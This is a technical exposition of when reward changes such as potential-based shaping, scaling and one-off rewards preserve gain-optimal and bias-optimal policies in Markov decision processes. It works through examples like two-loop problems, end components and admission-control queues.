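A fixed table of expected bonuses has no such guarantee. Suppose the designer of the two-loop example stores a bonus of +3 for going right and −3 for leaving B. The floor then becomes slippery, so going right leads to B with probability 2/3 and to A with probability 1/3. Without any bonus, right has a gain of (2/3 × 2)/2 = 2/3, so left is better with its gain of 1. With the stored table, the agent gets +3 on every trip to the right but loses 3 on only two trips out of three. This adds an average of 1 per trip, or 0.5 per step, and raises the gain of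 right to 7/6. The previously harmless bonus now makes the worse policy optimal. If the program had computed the bonus from the states visited, a slip to A would have earned no bonus, and right would still have a gain of 2/3.

The same caution applies to moving reward among an action's possible next states, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls S′-redistribution. The definition includes a transition function because a redistribution that preserves expected reward under one set of transition probabilities may change it under another.

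A bonus F(s, a, s′) that leaves every gain the same under all possible dynamics must be undiscounted shaping. In a deterministic loop from s to s′ and back, the total bonus must be zero whichever actions the agent uses, so F cannot depend on the action. For a fixed state s₀, let Φ(s) be the bonus for moving from s₀ to s. The total bonus must also be zero on the loop from s₀ to s to s′ and back to s₀, so Φ(s) + F(s, s′) − Φ(s′) = 0. Rearranging gives the shaping formula, F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

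Designers often know that some transitions are impossible, which leaves fewer dynamics to guard against. For discounted reward with γ < 1, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that discounted shaping with a bounded potential is still the only kind of bonus that preserves the optimal policies for every reward function and for all dynamics that respect a given list of allowed transitions. The result assumes that whenever the list allows two different next states from a state, it also allows different actions to lead to them.

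### Infinite state spaces

The telescoping proof works only if the leftover term, Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), divided by T, goes to zero as T grows. This always happens with finitely many states, because Φ is then bounded, but it may not happen on an infinite state space.

Suppose the states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each state, the agent can stay and earn 0.5, or move up by one and earn nothing. Always staying has the best gain, 0.5. With the potential Φ(n) = n, every move up earns a bonus of 1 and staying earns none. An agent that always moves up now averages 1, so the shaping has changed the optimal policy. Its bonuses over T steps still telescope, but they sum to T, so their average is 1 instead of 0.

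A bounded potential rules this out, and *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) includes that condition when it restates the discounted theorem for infinite state spaces. For the gain, it is enough that the expected potential after T steps grows more slowly than T under every policy. When costs are unbounded, *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) proves that shaping preserves the optimal policy under further conditions, including that the shaped cost is bounded below.

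## Rewards collected only in passing

When every state-action pair can recur, undiscounted shaping is the only reward change that leaves every policy's gain the same. Many problems contain pairs that cannot recur. For example, an agent may start up a machine once, or drive once from the loading bay to the warehouse floor, and never be able to return. It collects the rewards on such pairs only in passing, so they do not affect the gain.

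### Why these rewards vanish from the average

Suppose an agent following some policy uses a state-action pair a finite expected number of times, N, over an infinite run. Changing the reward on that pair by d changes the expected total reward over the first T steps by at most |d| × N. The expected average therefore changes by at most |d| × N / T, which goes to zero as T grows. A single penalty of 1000 lowers the average by 1 over the first thousand steps, by 0.001 over the first million, and by nothing in the limit.

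Dewanto and Gallagher note that a state in a Markov chain is transient exactly when the expected number of visits to it is finite. Rewards earned in a policy's transient states therefore don't affect its gain, and those states have no weight in its stationary occupancy.

A reward collected only in passing can be collected more than once. Suppose a robot has to crank a cold engine, for a reward of −1, and then check whether it has caught. The engine catches one time in ten, and otherwise the robot cranks again. On average, the robot cranks ten times and collects a total reward of −10. The engine eventually catches with probability 1, so the rewards from cranking don't affect the robot's gain.

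### End components

Changing rewards only on state-action pairs that do not recur under any policy leaves every policy's average reward unchanged. Researchers in verification, who prove properties of hardware and software models, have a standard tool for finding these pairs.

An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that an agent using only those actions cannot leave the set and can get from any state in it to any other. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a set of states in which the system can remain forever. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, so each state belongs to at most one maximal end component.

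A pair can recur exactly when it belongs to a maximal end component. An agent that keeps choosing at random among the component's actions never leaves and keeps using all of them. Conversely, Brázdil and colleagues state that under any policy, even one with memory, the agent ends up inside a single maximal end component with probability 1 and stays there. Any action available there but outside the component has some chance of leading out, since otherwise the component would not be maximal. An agent that used such an action infinitely often would eventually leave, so an agent that stays can use it only finitely often.

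Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, describe the basic algorithm for finding maximal end components:

1. Draw an arrow for every transition that has positive probability, and split the states into the largest groups within which every state can reach every other.
2. In each group, delete every state-action pair that has some chance of leading out of the group.
3. Repeat both steps on what is left, until there is nothing more to delete.

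The groups that still have actions at the end are the maximal end components, and the deleted pairs are the ones that can never recur. Deleting them is safe because an end component lies inside one group, so it cannot contain a pair that may leave that group. Every round except the last deletes at least one pair, and the computation takes polynomial time. The model checkers Storm and PRISM both implement it.

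The engine example shows why step 3 is necessary. The arrows run both ways between "cold" and "check", so these two states form a group. The first round deletes the pair at "check", because it may lead to a running engine. This leaves "check" with no actions, so the agent cannot get back from it to "cold". In the second round, "cold" is a group by itself and cranking leads out of it, so the algorithm deletes that pair too.

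The algorithm uses only the list of possible transitions, not their exact probabilities or the rewards. One computation therefore covers every later reward change, and errors in the estimated probabilities don't affect the result as long as the list is right. Yu and Heidt find the same regions with a decomposition they credit to Bather, which also needs only this list.

### The full equivalence class for the gain

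The result from the previous section now extends to all finite problems. A reward change d leaves every gain the same if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

d(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every pair that belongs to an end component.

On the other pairs, d can be anything.

The condition is necessary because each maximal end component, taken alone with its own actions, is a communicating problem. If a change preserves every gain, it preserves the gains of policies that stay inside the component, so the earlier proof gives a potential there. Different components share no states, so their potentials combine into a single Φ, with arbitrary values on the remaining states. Conversely, if the condition holds, the change is the shaping by Φ plus a remainder that is zero except on pairs that can never recur. Neither part affects any gain.

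These extra changes need not be shaping. Suppose the two-loop example also has a start state S, with two actions that both lead to H and have reward 0. No action leads back to S. If the designer changes the second action's reward to −1000, every policy still has a gain of 1 from S, so the two actions remain equally good under this criterion, as they would for any values of the two rewards. Shaping could not have produced this change, because it adds the same amount, Φ(H) − Φ(S), to both rewards, and here the first changes by 0 and the second by −1000.

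We see the same thing when we count the independent ways to change the rewards. The enlarged example has four states, and adding a constant to the potential leaves the rewards unchanged, so shaping gives three. The full class gives four: two from potentials on H, A and B, and one for each of the two pairs at S.

The procedure in the previous section assumed a communicating problem. Here, the linear equations in its first step would have no solution, which would wrongly indicate that the ranking had changed. If the problem has only one maximal end component, leaving out the equations for pairs that can never recur fixes this. The linear program in the second step works unchanged. Even if the designer added a bonus of 1000 at S, the inequality would hold with g = 1, h(H) = 0.5 and h(S) = 999.5. Raising h(S) doesn't affect the inequality at other states because nothing leads to S.

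Someone who watches a gain-optimal agent start from S learns nothing about the charge, which matters when one tries to infer rewards from behaviour.

### Staying, leaving and choosing where to settle

The rule applies only if no policy can keep collecting the reward forever, so checking the current policy is not enough. Consider a waiting room where the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 per step, or leave for good to a place where the best gain is 1. The optimal policy leaves at once, so the waiting room is transient under that policy. But the agent could stay forever, so the room and the action "stay" form an end component, and changing the reward for staying can change which policies are optimal.

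If that reward rises from 0 to 0.9, leaving is still the only optimal choice. But the gain of a policy that stays also rises from 0 to 0.9, and may now exceed the gain of some other policy. At exactly 1, staying and leaving tie, so the optimal set grows. At 1.1, staying is better and the agent never leaves. Yu and Heidt classify regions the same way, comparing the best gain inside the region with the best gain available by exiting to determine whether it is gain-optimal to remain, to exit, or to do either.

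The action "leave" is available in the same state, but the agent can take it only once. Its reward can therefore be set to any value, such as a bonus or a penalty of 1000, without changing the optimal policies. The test has to cover state-action pairs because testing states alone would miss this difference.

Leaving may also involve a choice between destinations. Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula that separates this choice from the rewards along the way:

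best gain from s = max over policies of Σ (probability of settling in M) × (best gain inside M),

where the sum runs over the maximal end components M. Rewards collected before settling do not appear in it. Nor do any rewards appear in the first of the two optimality equations for multichain problems.

Suppose the east door of a lobby leads with equal probability to a region with gain 3 or one with gain 1, while the west door always leads to a region with gain 1.8, and no region has a way out. The east door is optimal because its gain is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. A penalty of 1000 for using it doesn't change this, because it is incurred only once and so doesn't affect the long-run average. But if the chance of reaching the good region falls from 50% to 30%, the east door's gain drops to 1.6 and the west door becomes optimal.

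This also limits the changes that are safe inside the regions. Adding 0.3 to the rewards in the western region alone raises its gain to 2.1 and reverses the choice of door. If an agent can choose between regions, the designer has to use the same shift and the same scale in all of them. The designer can still raise the potential Φ by a constant throughout one region, because this changes only the rewards for entering or leaving that region for good, which don't affect the gain.

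### A one-off bonus

The gain and a discounted criterion can favor different choices even when the rewards are modest. Suppose one door gives a reward of 5 when the agent goes through it and then 1.00 per step forever, while the other gives 0 and then 1.01 per step forever. The gains are 1.00 and 1.01, so the second door is the only gain-optimal choice. This would still be true if the first door's initial reward were a million.

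With a discount factor γ, the first door is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ) and the second is worth 1.01γ/(1 − γ). The second is better when

0.01γ/(1 − γ) > 5, that is, when γ > 500/501 ≈ 0.998.

| γ | Value of the first door | Value of the second door | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 9.09 | First |
| 0.99 | 104 | 99.99 | First |
| 0.998 | 504 | 503.99 | First |
| 0.999 | 1004 | 1008.99 | Second |

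Without discounting, the second door's total reward catches up 500 steps past the door, since 500 × 0.01 = 5. But an agent with γ = 0.99, which seems patient, takes the bonus and gives up the higher income.

In general, a bonus of b against an advantage of δ per step moves the threshold to b/(b + δ). Raising the bonus from 5 to 5000 moves it to about 0.999998. A reward change that doesn't affect the gain can therefore push the required discount factor as close to one as we like, but never to one. Dewanto and Gallagher use the term "critical" for the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal. They note that it is hard to determine even when the transitions and rewards are known, and that it varies between instances of the same kind of problem. Someone who uses a large γ as a substitute for average reward would have to recheck it after every change to a one-off reward.

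### Whether the average should ignore them

Ignoring the start is desirable when measuring how well a system runs. Ashok and colleagues describe the long-run average as the standard way to model performance properties such as the average delay between requests and grants. A few slow responses while a server warms up are little evidence of how it will perform over years of operation. In verification, an objective is called prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite opening never changes the verdict on a run. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists long-run average objectives as prefix-independent and total-payoff objectives as not.

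In unichain problems, a policy's gain is the same from every start state. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that methods that adjust a policy's parameters to raise the gain therefore need no assumption about where the agent starts. The discounted versions optimise for a particular distribution of start states, and the resulting policy may be worse from others.

Ignoring one-off rewards is a defect when they represent real harm or loss. In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021), Dewanto and Gallagher object that the gain measures only steady-state performance and ignores how the agent behaves in transient states. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the agent has to reach a certain state to exit to a region with gain 1. The direct route gives a reward of −K, while a detour of one extra step gives 2. Both routes are gain-optimal, although the detour earns K + 2 more and K can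 be arbitrarily large. Their basic algorithm, which provably finds gain-optimal policies, takes the direct route if its designer has set it to reach the exit in the fewest steps.

A bigger penalty does not help, because a one-off penalty of any size leaves the gain unchanged. One remedy is to change the criterion to include the bias, which counts passing rewards and so determines which of the two routes is better. This would still not make an agent choose the first door in the bonus example, because that choice is not gain-optimal.

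If avoiding a one-off harm is worth giving up some long-run reward, the designer has to express that through a recurring reward. For example, the agent could receive a small penalty at every step after it has caused damage. The state must then record that the damage happened, and the designer has to decide how much reward per step is worth giving up to prevent it. A single penalty of 1000 has no equivalent per-step rate, since any constant penalty, however small, eventually adds up to more than 1000. To study safety where some actions are irrecoverable, Dai instead counts how often a learner has to reset its environment and treats the count as a second kind of reward.

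Sometimes an event that the model treats as a one-off actually recurs. A company that puts a new robot into service every week pays the start-up cost every week, even though each robot incurs it only once. For episodic tasks, Dewanto and Gallagher recommend modelling the repetition explicitly by having the final state lead back to a start state, so that the states along the way recur. If the two doors belong to a task that restarts after n steps behind the door, each run earns 5 + n through the first door and 1.01n through the second. The runs are equally long, so the second door has the higher gain only when n is more than 500. With restarts after 100 steps, the first door is better because the bonus of 5 brings its reward per run to 105, against 101 for the second.

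## Testing whether a reward change preserves bias-optimal policies

The bias depends on some rewards that don't affect the gain, so a reward change can preserve the gain-optimal policies and still alter the bias-optimal ones. In the simplest case, the designer changes rewards only on state-action pairs that can never recur. The bias from each state then shifts by the expected total of those changes along the way. In the two-loop example with the extra start state S, subtracting 1000 from the reward for the second action at S doesn't affect any gain, but it lowers the bias at S by 1000 for a policy that takes that action, so the two actions no longer tie.

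Positive scaling and constant shifts still preserve bias-optimal policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every bias by c. Adding a constant k to every reward raises the gain by k, so reward minus gain stays the same, and so does the bias.

In a communicating problem with more than one state, a constant shift is the only reward change that leaves every policy's bias unchanged. If a policy's bias h is the same under both reward functions, subtracting the recursion h = r − g + P h for one from that for the other shows that the expected change in reward in each state equals the change in gain from that state. A policy that takes every action with positive probability has the same gain from every start state, so its expected change in reward must be the same in every state. This holds however the policy weights the actions in any one state, so every action's reward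 must change by the same amount.

Undiscounted shaping therefore always changes some biases. What matters is whether it changes them by different amounts for different gain-optimal policies.

### How shaping changes the bias

Take a policy with transition matrix P, limiting matrix P*, gain g and bias h. Shaping with a potential Φ turns its reward vector r into r′ = r + PΦ − Φ and leaves g unchanged. The new bias is

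h′ = h − Φ + P*Φ.

To prove this, we check the two conditions that determine the bias. The first is the recursion. Since P P* = P*,

r′ − g + P h′ = (r + PΦ − Φ) − g + (P h − PΦ + P*Φ) = (r − g + P h) − Φ + P*Φ = h′.

The second is that the biases average to zero in the long run. Since P* h = 0 and P* P* = P*, we get P* h′ = 0 − P*Φ + P*Φ = 0. The formula also follows from applying both sides of the identity (I − P + P*)⁻¹ (P − I) = P* − I to Φ. Yu and Heidt use this identity for other purposes.

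The two new terms come from the telescoping sum. Over T steps, shaping adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the total reward. This vanishes from the average but not from the bias, which is the intercept of the line around which the total reward settles. Shaping subtracts the starting potential, Φ(s₀), from the bias and adds (P*Φ)(s₀), the policy's long-run average potential, which is the limit of the time-averaged expected value of Φ(s_T).

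The first term is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so it cannot affect a comparison between them. The second term depends on where the policy spends its time, so among gain-optimal policies, shaping favours those that spend more time in states with high potential.

### The test

Shaping preserves the set of gain-optimal policies, so only these need comparing. If P*Φ is the same for all of them, then at any given state shaping changes all their biases by the same amount, so the bias-optimal policies stay the same.

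If P*Φ differs between two gain-optimal policies, the difference in their biases changes by exactly that amount, but this need not change which policy is better. A policy whose bias is lower by 1 at some state becomes the better one there only if its average potential from that state is higher by more than 1. The change is at most the gap between the highest and lowest potential on the two policies' recurrent states. If the policies have equal bias at a state, any difference in average potential from that state makes one better than the other there.

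One can run the test without listing policies, because P*Φ is itself a gain. It is the gain a policy would have if the reward in each state s were Φ(s). In a communicating problem, take the list from step 3 of the earlier procedure, which contains the state-action pairs that recur under some gain-optimal policy. All gain-optimal policies have the same average potential if and only if there are a number m and a function Ψ with

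Φ(s) = m + Ψ(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) for every pair (s, a) on the list.

If the equations have a solution, the Ψ terms average to zero under every gain-optimal policy, so the average potential is m. The converse follows from applying the earlier argument about changes that leave every gain the same to the pairs on the list.

Two simple conditions often make this calculation unnecessary. The first is that all gain-optimal policies share a single stationary distribution, in which case any potential preserves the bias-optimal policies. This happens when the gain-optimal policies differ only in what they do before reaching the same recurrent states. In Lewis and Puterman's example, the agent receives a reward of either 100 or 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2, then stays there. Any potential adds Φ(2) − Φ(1) to both choices, so the first still earns 99 more.

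The other condition is that Φ is constant on all the states that recur under gain-optimal policies, though it can take any values elsewhere. For example, a designer can use a potential to guide a robot from the loading bay to the warehouse floor without affecting the bias comparison, provided the potential is constant across the part of the floor that the robot keeps returning to under gain-optimal policies.

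Many reward changes combine several of these operations. Suppose the designer scales the rewards by c, adds a constant, shapes with Φ, and also changes some rewards on pairs that can never recur. The effects add up:

h′ = c h − Φ + P*Φ + (expected total of the changes to passing rewards).

The sum of the last two terms must then be the same for all gain-optimal policies. A designer can therefore use a one-off reward to cancel a difference in average potential.

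### A flip in the two-loop example

Let Φ(B) = k and Φ(H) = Φ(A) = 0. An agent that always goes left spends no time at B in the long run, so its average potential is 0. An agent that always goes right spends half its time there, so its average potential is k/2. From H, where Φ is zero, the new biases are

0.5 for left and −0.5 + k/2 for right.

They are equal at k = 2, and right is better when k > 2. The case k = 2 is the one from the first section, where the payment moved from B to H.

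We can check k = 3, the potential from the gain test, by hand. An agent that starts at H and always goes right collects 3, −1, 3, −1, …, with a gain of 1. Subtracting the gain from each reward leaves 2, −2, 2, −2, …, so the running totals are 2, 0, 2, 0, …, which average 1. This agrees with −0.5 + 3/2. The rewards on the left-hand loop haven't changed, so the bias of left at H is still 0.5. The formula gives the other entries.

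| Start state | Left, original | Right, original | Left, with Φ(B) = 3 | Right, with Φ(B) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Left was ahead by 1 from every state under the original reward, but right is ahead by 0.5 from every state under the shaped reward, even though the shaped reward passed the gain test with no slack anywhere.

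The agent receives a bonus of 3 on arriving at B and loses it one step later. It then returns to B and receives the bonus again, so it holds the bonus half the time. From H, the total rewards after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps are 2, 2, 4 and 4 for left and 3, 2, 5 and 4 for right. The totals are equal after an even number of steps, and right is ahead by 1 after an odd number, when the agent is at B and has not yet lost the 3.

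Mixing the two actions never gives a higher bias at H than always taking the better one. A policy that goes left with probability q has a bias at H of q − 0.5 + (1 − q)k/2, which is largest at q = 1 when k is below 2 and at q = 0 when k is above 2.

With an arbitrary potential, left's lead is 1 − [Φ(B) − Φ(A)]/2. Giving A and B the same potential, however large, therefore leaves the lead at 1, and the potential at H doesn't matter. A potential equal to the optimal bias, discussed in "Using a potential to make the best action visible", has Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and produces an exact tie. The threshold scales with the rewards, so if they were all ten times larger, k would have to exceed 20 to reverse the order.

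The term P*Φ reappears as a limit of discounted values in "Mixing discounted and undiscounted shaping, and what Blackwell optimality requires".

### When customers pay

Two results about queues show the same reversal in a practical problem. In an M/M/1 queue, customers arrive at random at a constant average rate, and a single server takes an exponentially distributed time to serve each one. A gatekeeper decides whether to admit each new arrival. The gatekeeper receives a payment R for each admitted customer and pays a holding cost that depends on the number of customers in the system. A policy with control limit N admits new arrivals as long as fewer than N customers are in the system.

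Haviv and Puterman (1998), in *Bias Optimality in Controlled Queueing Systems*, studied the case in which customers pay on entry. They showed that every gain-optimal stationary policy whose gain and bias satisfy the optimality equation is a control limit policy. There are at most two such policies, and if there are two, their limits are consecutive integers. In that case, the policy with the larger limit is the only bias-optimal stationary policy, and is therefore also Blackwell-optimal. They conjectured that the policy with the lower limit would be bias-optimal if customers paid on completion of service instead, and Lewis and Puterman (2000) confirmed this in *A note on bias optimality in controlled queueing systems*.

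The customers, the payments and the holding costs are the same in both versions. Only the time of payment differs, and moving it is a case of undiscounted shaping. Start from payment on entry and let

Φ = −R × (number of customers in the system).

Admitting a customer lowers the potential by R, which cancels the payment on entry. Completing a service raises the potential by R, which creates a payment on completion. Rejecting a customer leaves both the potential and the payments unchanged.

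The average potential P*Φ is then −R times the average number of customers in the system. A larger control limit keeps more customers in the system on average, so its average potential is lower. By the formula, moving the payment to completion therefore lowers the larger limit's bias relative to the smaller limit's. This need not reverse their order, because the larger limit has the higher bias before the change. Establishing a reversal requires a calculation or Lewis and Puterman's general proof.

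In a small discrete-time version, at each step either a customer arrives or the server finishes a job, with probability ½ each. Finishing has no effect when the system is empty. Here R = 6, and each customer in the system costs 1 per step.

With a limit of 1, the system is empty half the time and holds one customer the other half. The gatekeeper admits a customer on a quarter of all steps, which brings in an average of 1.5 per step. Holding costs average 0.5 per step, so the gain is 1. With a limit of 2, the system holds 0, 1 and 2 customers for a third of the time each. The gatekeeper admits a customer on a third of all steps, which brings in an average of 2 per step. Holding costs average 1 per step, so the gain is again 1. A limit of 3 has a gain of only 0.75, and admitting nobody has a gain of 0.

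| Control limit | Gain | Average number in system | P*Φ | Bias from empty, payment on entry | Bias from empty, payment on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −6 | 4.67 | −1.33 |

The potential of an empty system is zero, so each entry in the last column is the sum of the two before it. The reward change turns the larger limit's lead of 2.67 into a deficit of 0.33, a drop of 3.

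A gatekeeper who keeps more customers in the system has collected more money for service not yet given if customers pay on entry, but has borne more holding costs for money not yet received if they pay on completion. Neither effect changes the long-run average reward.

These ties also matter for learning algorithms. In *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single-Server Queuing System*, Cohen, Subramanian and Zhang (2024) consider a dispatcher who collects the payment on completion and does not know the arrival and service rates. They measure how much profit the dispatcher loses compared with an optimal policy that knows the rates. For some rates, two limits are optimal, and so is any policy that alternates between them at random. They therefore had to choose a particular random mixture of the two as their benchmark. By Lewis and Puterman's result, the bias criterion would pick the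 lower limit.

Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, tested an algorithm on an admission-control queue and reported that it used the queue much more efficiently than a method that seeks only gain-optimal policies. The admission limit such an algorithm should learn depends on when customers pay, which a modeller could easily treat as a bookkeeping detail.

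Moving the payment from arrival to completion may not be pure shaping when customers can leave before being served. *Service Rate Control in Queues with Abandonments* (2025) compares the two payment times in such a queue. A customer who leaves early has paid if payment is due on arrival, but not if it is due on completion. Charging on completion therefore lowers the gain by R times the rate at which customers abandon the queue, and may change the gain-optimal policies. If customers who left early were refunded, the two arrangements would again differ only by shaping with the potential above.

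### Potentials at the end of an episode

The same term causes a well-known mistake in tasks that end. If every policy reaches a terminal state, all policies have the same gain, the bias is the expected total reward, and P*Φ is the expected potential of the terminal state that the policy reaches. Shaping therefore favours policies that end in states with high potential.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping makes the worse goal look better. From a state with zero potential, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 in a goal with potential 1000. Another ends it with a reward of 100 in a goal with potential 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 0 + 1000 = 1000 and 100 + 10 = 110, so the worse goal has the higher total. With discounted shaping, the totals are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the worse goal's total is higher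 for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Setting the potential of the terminal state to zero and applying the shaping formula as usual solves the problem, because the last step then subtracts all the potential the agent has accumulated. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the last transition. This doesn't work, because the agent keeps the potential it gained up to that point, and the states just before the goals can have equally misleading potentials.

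Grześ also writes the undiscounted problem as a linear program and finds that any potential is safe if it has the same value at every goal, so setting that value to zero is a convention. This is the second easy condition above, because the goals are the states that recur. Bahrpeyma states more generally that the term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions.

The rule also covers episodes that the program cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The state where such an episode stops is terminal for shaping, so its potential must count as zero there, but the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, episodes stop after at most 324 steps, and the leftover term is at most γ³²⁴ times the largest potential. At γ = 0.99, that is about 4% of the largest potential, but without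 discounting the term does not shrink as episodes get longer.

With several agents, the leftover term can create new Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Grześ considers a game in which two agents move twice and end with a shared payoff of 10, 9 or −10. In the original game, no equilibrium leads to −10. Placing a large enough potential on that outcome creates an equilibrium that does, and without discounting, any potential above 20 is enough.

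Setting the potential to zero at terminal states is not enough to preserve bias-optimal policies if the agent can avoid ending the episode without lowering its gain. Suppose an agent is in a state with potential 5, where waiting gives a reward of 0 per step and ending the episode gives a reward of 3. Both choices have a gain of 0, but ending has a bias 3 higher. After shaping, ending gives 3 + 0 − 5 = −2 and waiting still gives 0, so the bias-optimal policy is to wait forever. The formula gives the same result, because the average potential is 5 if the agent waits and 0 if it ends the episode.

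Grześ's assumptions exclude this case. For undiscounted tasks without a step limit, he assumes that the agent can reach a goal from any state and that every non-goal state gives a negative reward. A policy that never reaches a goal then has negative gain and cannot be optimal. If waiting gives zero reward, the potential must also be zero in every state where the agent can wait forever.

### Recovering the original bias-optimal policies

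A designer may want to keep a potential that fails the test, for example because it speeds up learning. The original bias-optimal policies are still recoverable in two stages. First, find the gain-optimal policies with the shaped reward. Then compare their biases after adding back what shaping took away:

h = h′ + Φ − P*Φ.

In the two-loop example with k = 3, the shaped biases at H are 0.5 for left and 1 for right. Adding back Φ − P*Φ gives 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5 for left and 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 for right, so left again has the higher bias.

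A large problem has too many gain-optimal policies to compare one at a time, but the second stage can be written as another average-reward problem. Let u be a solution for h in the original reward's optimality equation. If a policy chooses a maximising action in every state, its bias is u − P*u, which one can check with the same two conditions as before. Among these policies, the one with the lowest long-run average of u has the highest bias, so finding it means maximising the gain with −u as the reward in each state.

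Cao and Zhang (2005) derive this equivalence in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes* for problems in which every state recurs under every policy. In *A probabilistic analysis of bias optimality in unichain Markov decision processes*, Lewis and Puterman (2001) also turn the bias problem into one of minimising an average cost, and use that form to explain why the bias implicitly discounts later rewards. The two-loop example illustrates the reason. The value of u is high at B because a reward arrives on the next step. An agent that keeps returning to B spends half its time waiting for a reward that an agent on the left-hand loop would already have.

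Shaping replaces u with u − Φ, so the designer must add Φ back before the second stage. The procedure for a unichain problem is as follows.

1. Solve the optimality equation with the shaped reward, and keep the actions that attain the maximum in each state. These are the same actions as for the original reward.
2. Add Φ to the solution vector.
3. Among the policies that use only the kept actions, find one with the lowest long-run average of the resulting vector. It is bias-optimal for the original reward.

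With k = 3, the first step gives 0.5 at H, −0.5 at A and −1.5 at B, and keeps both actions at H. Skipping the second step would give averages of 0 for left and −0.5 for right, and lead to choosing right. Adding Φ raises the entry at B to 1.5. The averages are then 0 for left and 1 for right, so left is correct.

The procedure relies on the solution of the optimality equation being unique up to a constant. This holds in a unichain problem because any two optimal policies share a recurrent state. If they didn't, a policy that followed each of them on its own recurrent states would have two recurrent classes. In other problems, the equation can have solutions that differ by more than a constant, and the maximising actions for some of them may exclude the bias-optimal policies.

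Cao and Zhang give a policy iteration algorithm that also covers those problems. It starts from any gain-optimal policy, so a designer can use shaping to find that policy and then switch to the original reward. Each round has two steps.

1. Compute the current policy's bias h, and a second vector w that solves w = −h + P w with P* w = 0. This is the bias the policy would have if its reward in each state were −h.
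2. In each state, consider only the actions that give away no future gain. Switch to an action with a higher value of r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′). If an action ties with the current one on this value, switch to it if it has a higher value of Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′).

Cao and Zhang prove that the algorithm stops at a bias-optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

Suppose that training with k = 3 produced a policy that always goes right. Under the original reward, its bias is −1.5 at A and 0.5 at B. From H, going left has value 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and going right has value 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the actions tie. The second vector is 1.75 at A and −0.25 at B, so the algorithm switches to left. In the next round, the second vector is 0.25 at A and −1.75 at B, so the algorithm stops there. If the designer had left the shaping in place, the second vector in the first round would have been −0.5 at A and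 0.5 at B, and the agent would have kept going right.

An older paper, *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem*, splits the task of finding a bias-optimal policy into three ordinary decision problems. These are solved in sequence, each by linear programming or policy iteration.

The tie at H also means that a learning algorithm needs the second stage. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, ran an algorithm on the same two loops with a discount factor of 0.999. The algorithm estimated a value of 0.493 for going left and 0.492 for going right. The true bias is 0.5 for both, because an agent that has settled on the left-hand loop loses nothing in total by going round the right-hand loop once. Schneckenreither breaks the tie with a second set of estimates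 at a discount factor of 0.8, 0.555 for left and 0.145 for right.

Yu and Heidt instead learn an estimate of the optimal bias and then run their gain-optimal algorithm with the negative of that estimate as the reward. To get the estimate, they subtract the estimated gain from the rewards and learn discounted values with γ close to one. These values alone would in principle identify a bias-optimal policy, but the gaps between tied actions shrink as γ approaches one, and telling the actions apart can require a prohibitive number of samples. If shaping helped to find the gain, the designer has to remove the shaping before learning these values, since otherwise they approach the optimal bias of the shaped reward.

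## Mixing discounted and undiscounted shaping, and what Blackwell optimality requires

Discounted and undiscounted shaping suit different criteria, and using either with the wrong criterion can change which policies are optimal. The two bonuses differ only by the factor γ in front of Φ(s′) and look almost the same at γ = 0.99, so a designer can easily use the wrong one, for example by reusing a discounted agent's shaping code to train an average-reward agent.

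### Which changes are safe at a fixed discount factor

Fix a γ below 1. Discounted shaping turns a policy's reward vector r into r + γPΦ − Φ, which is r − (I − γP)Φ. Since V_γ = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, the new value is

V′_γ = V_γ − Φ.

Every policy's value from a given start state therefore changes by the same amount. We can also see this along a single path, where the discounted bonuses over T steps telescope to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Bahrpeyma points out that the first term vanishes as T grows because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Without discounting, that term remains and produces the P*Φ in the bias.

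Only discounted shaping changes every policy's value by the same vector. Suppose a change d in the expected rewards changes every policy's value by the same vector −Φ. Then d = −(I − γP)Φ = γPΦ − Φ for every policy, which is discounted shaping.

We saw earlier that positive scaling also keeps the ranking of policies, and that no other change in the expected rewards does. The class at a given γ is therefore

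r′(s, a) = c r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with c > 0.

This is the class for the gain with a γ inserted and the constant k left out. The constant can be omitted because discounted shaping can produce it, using a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. That potential grows without limit in magnitude as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 no potential can produce the constant.

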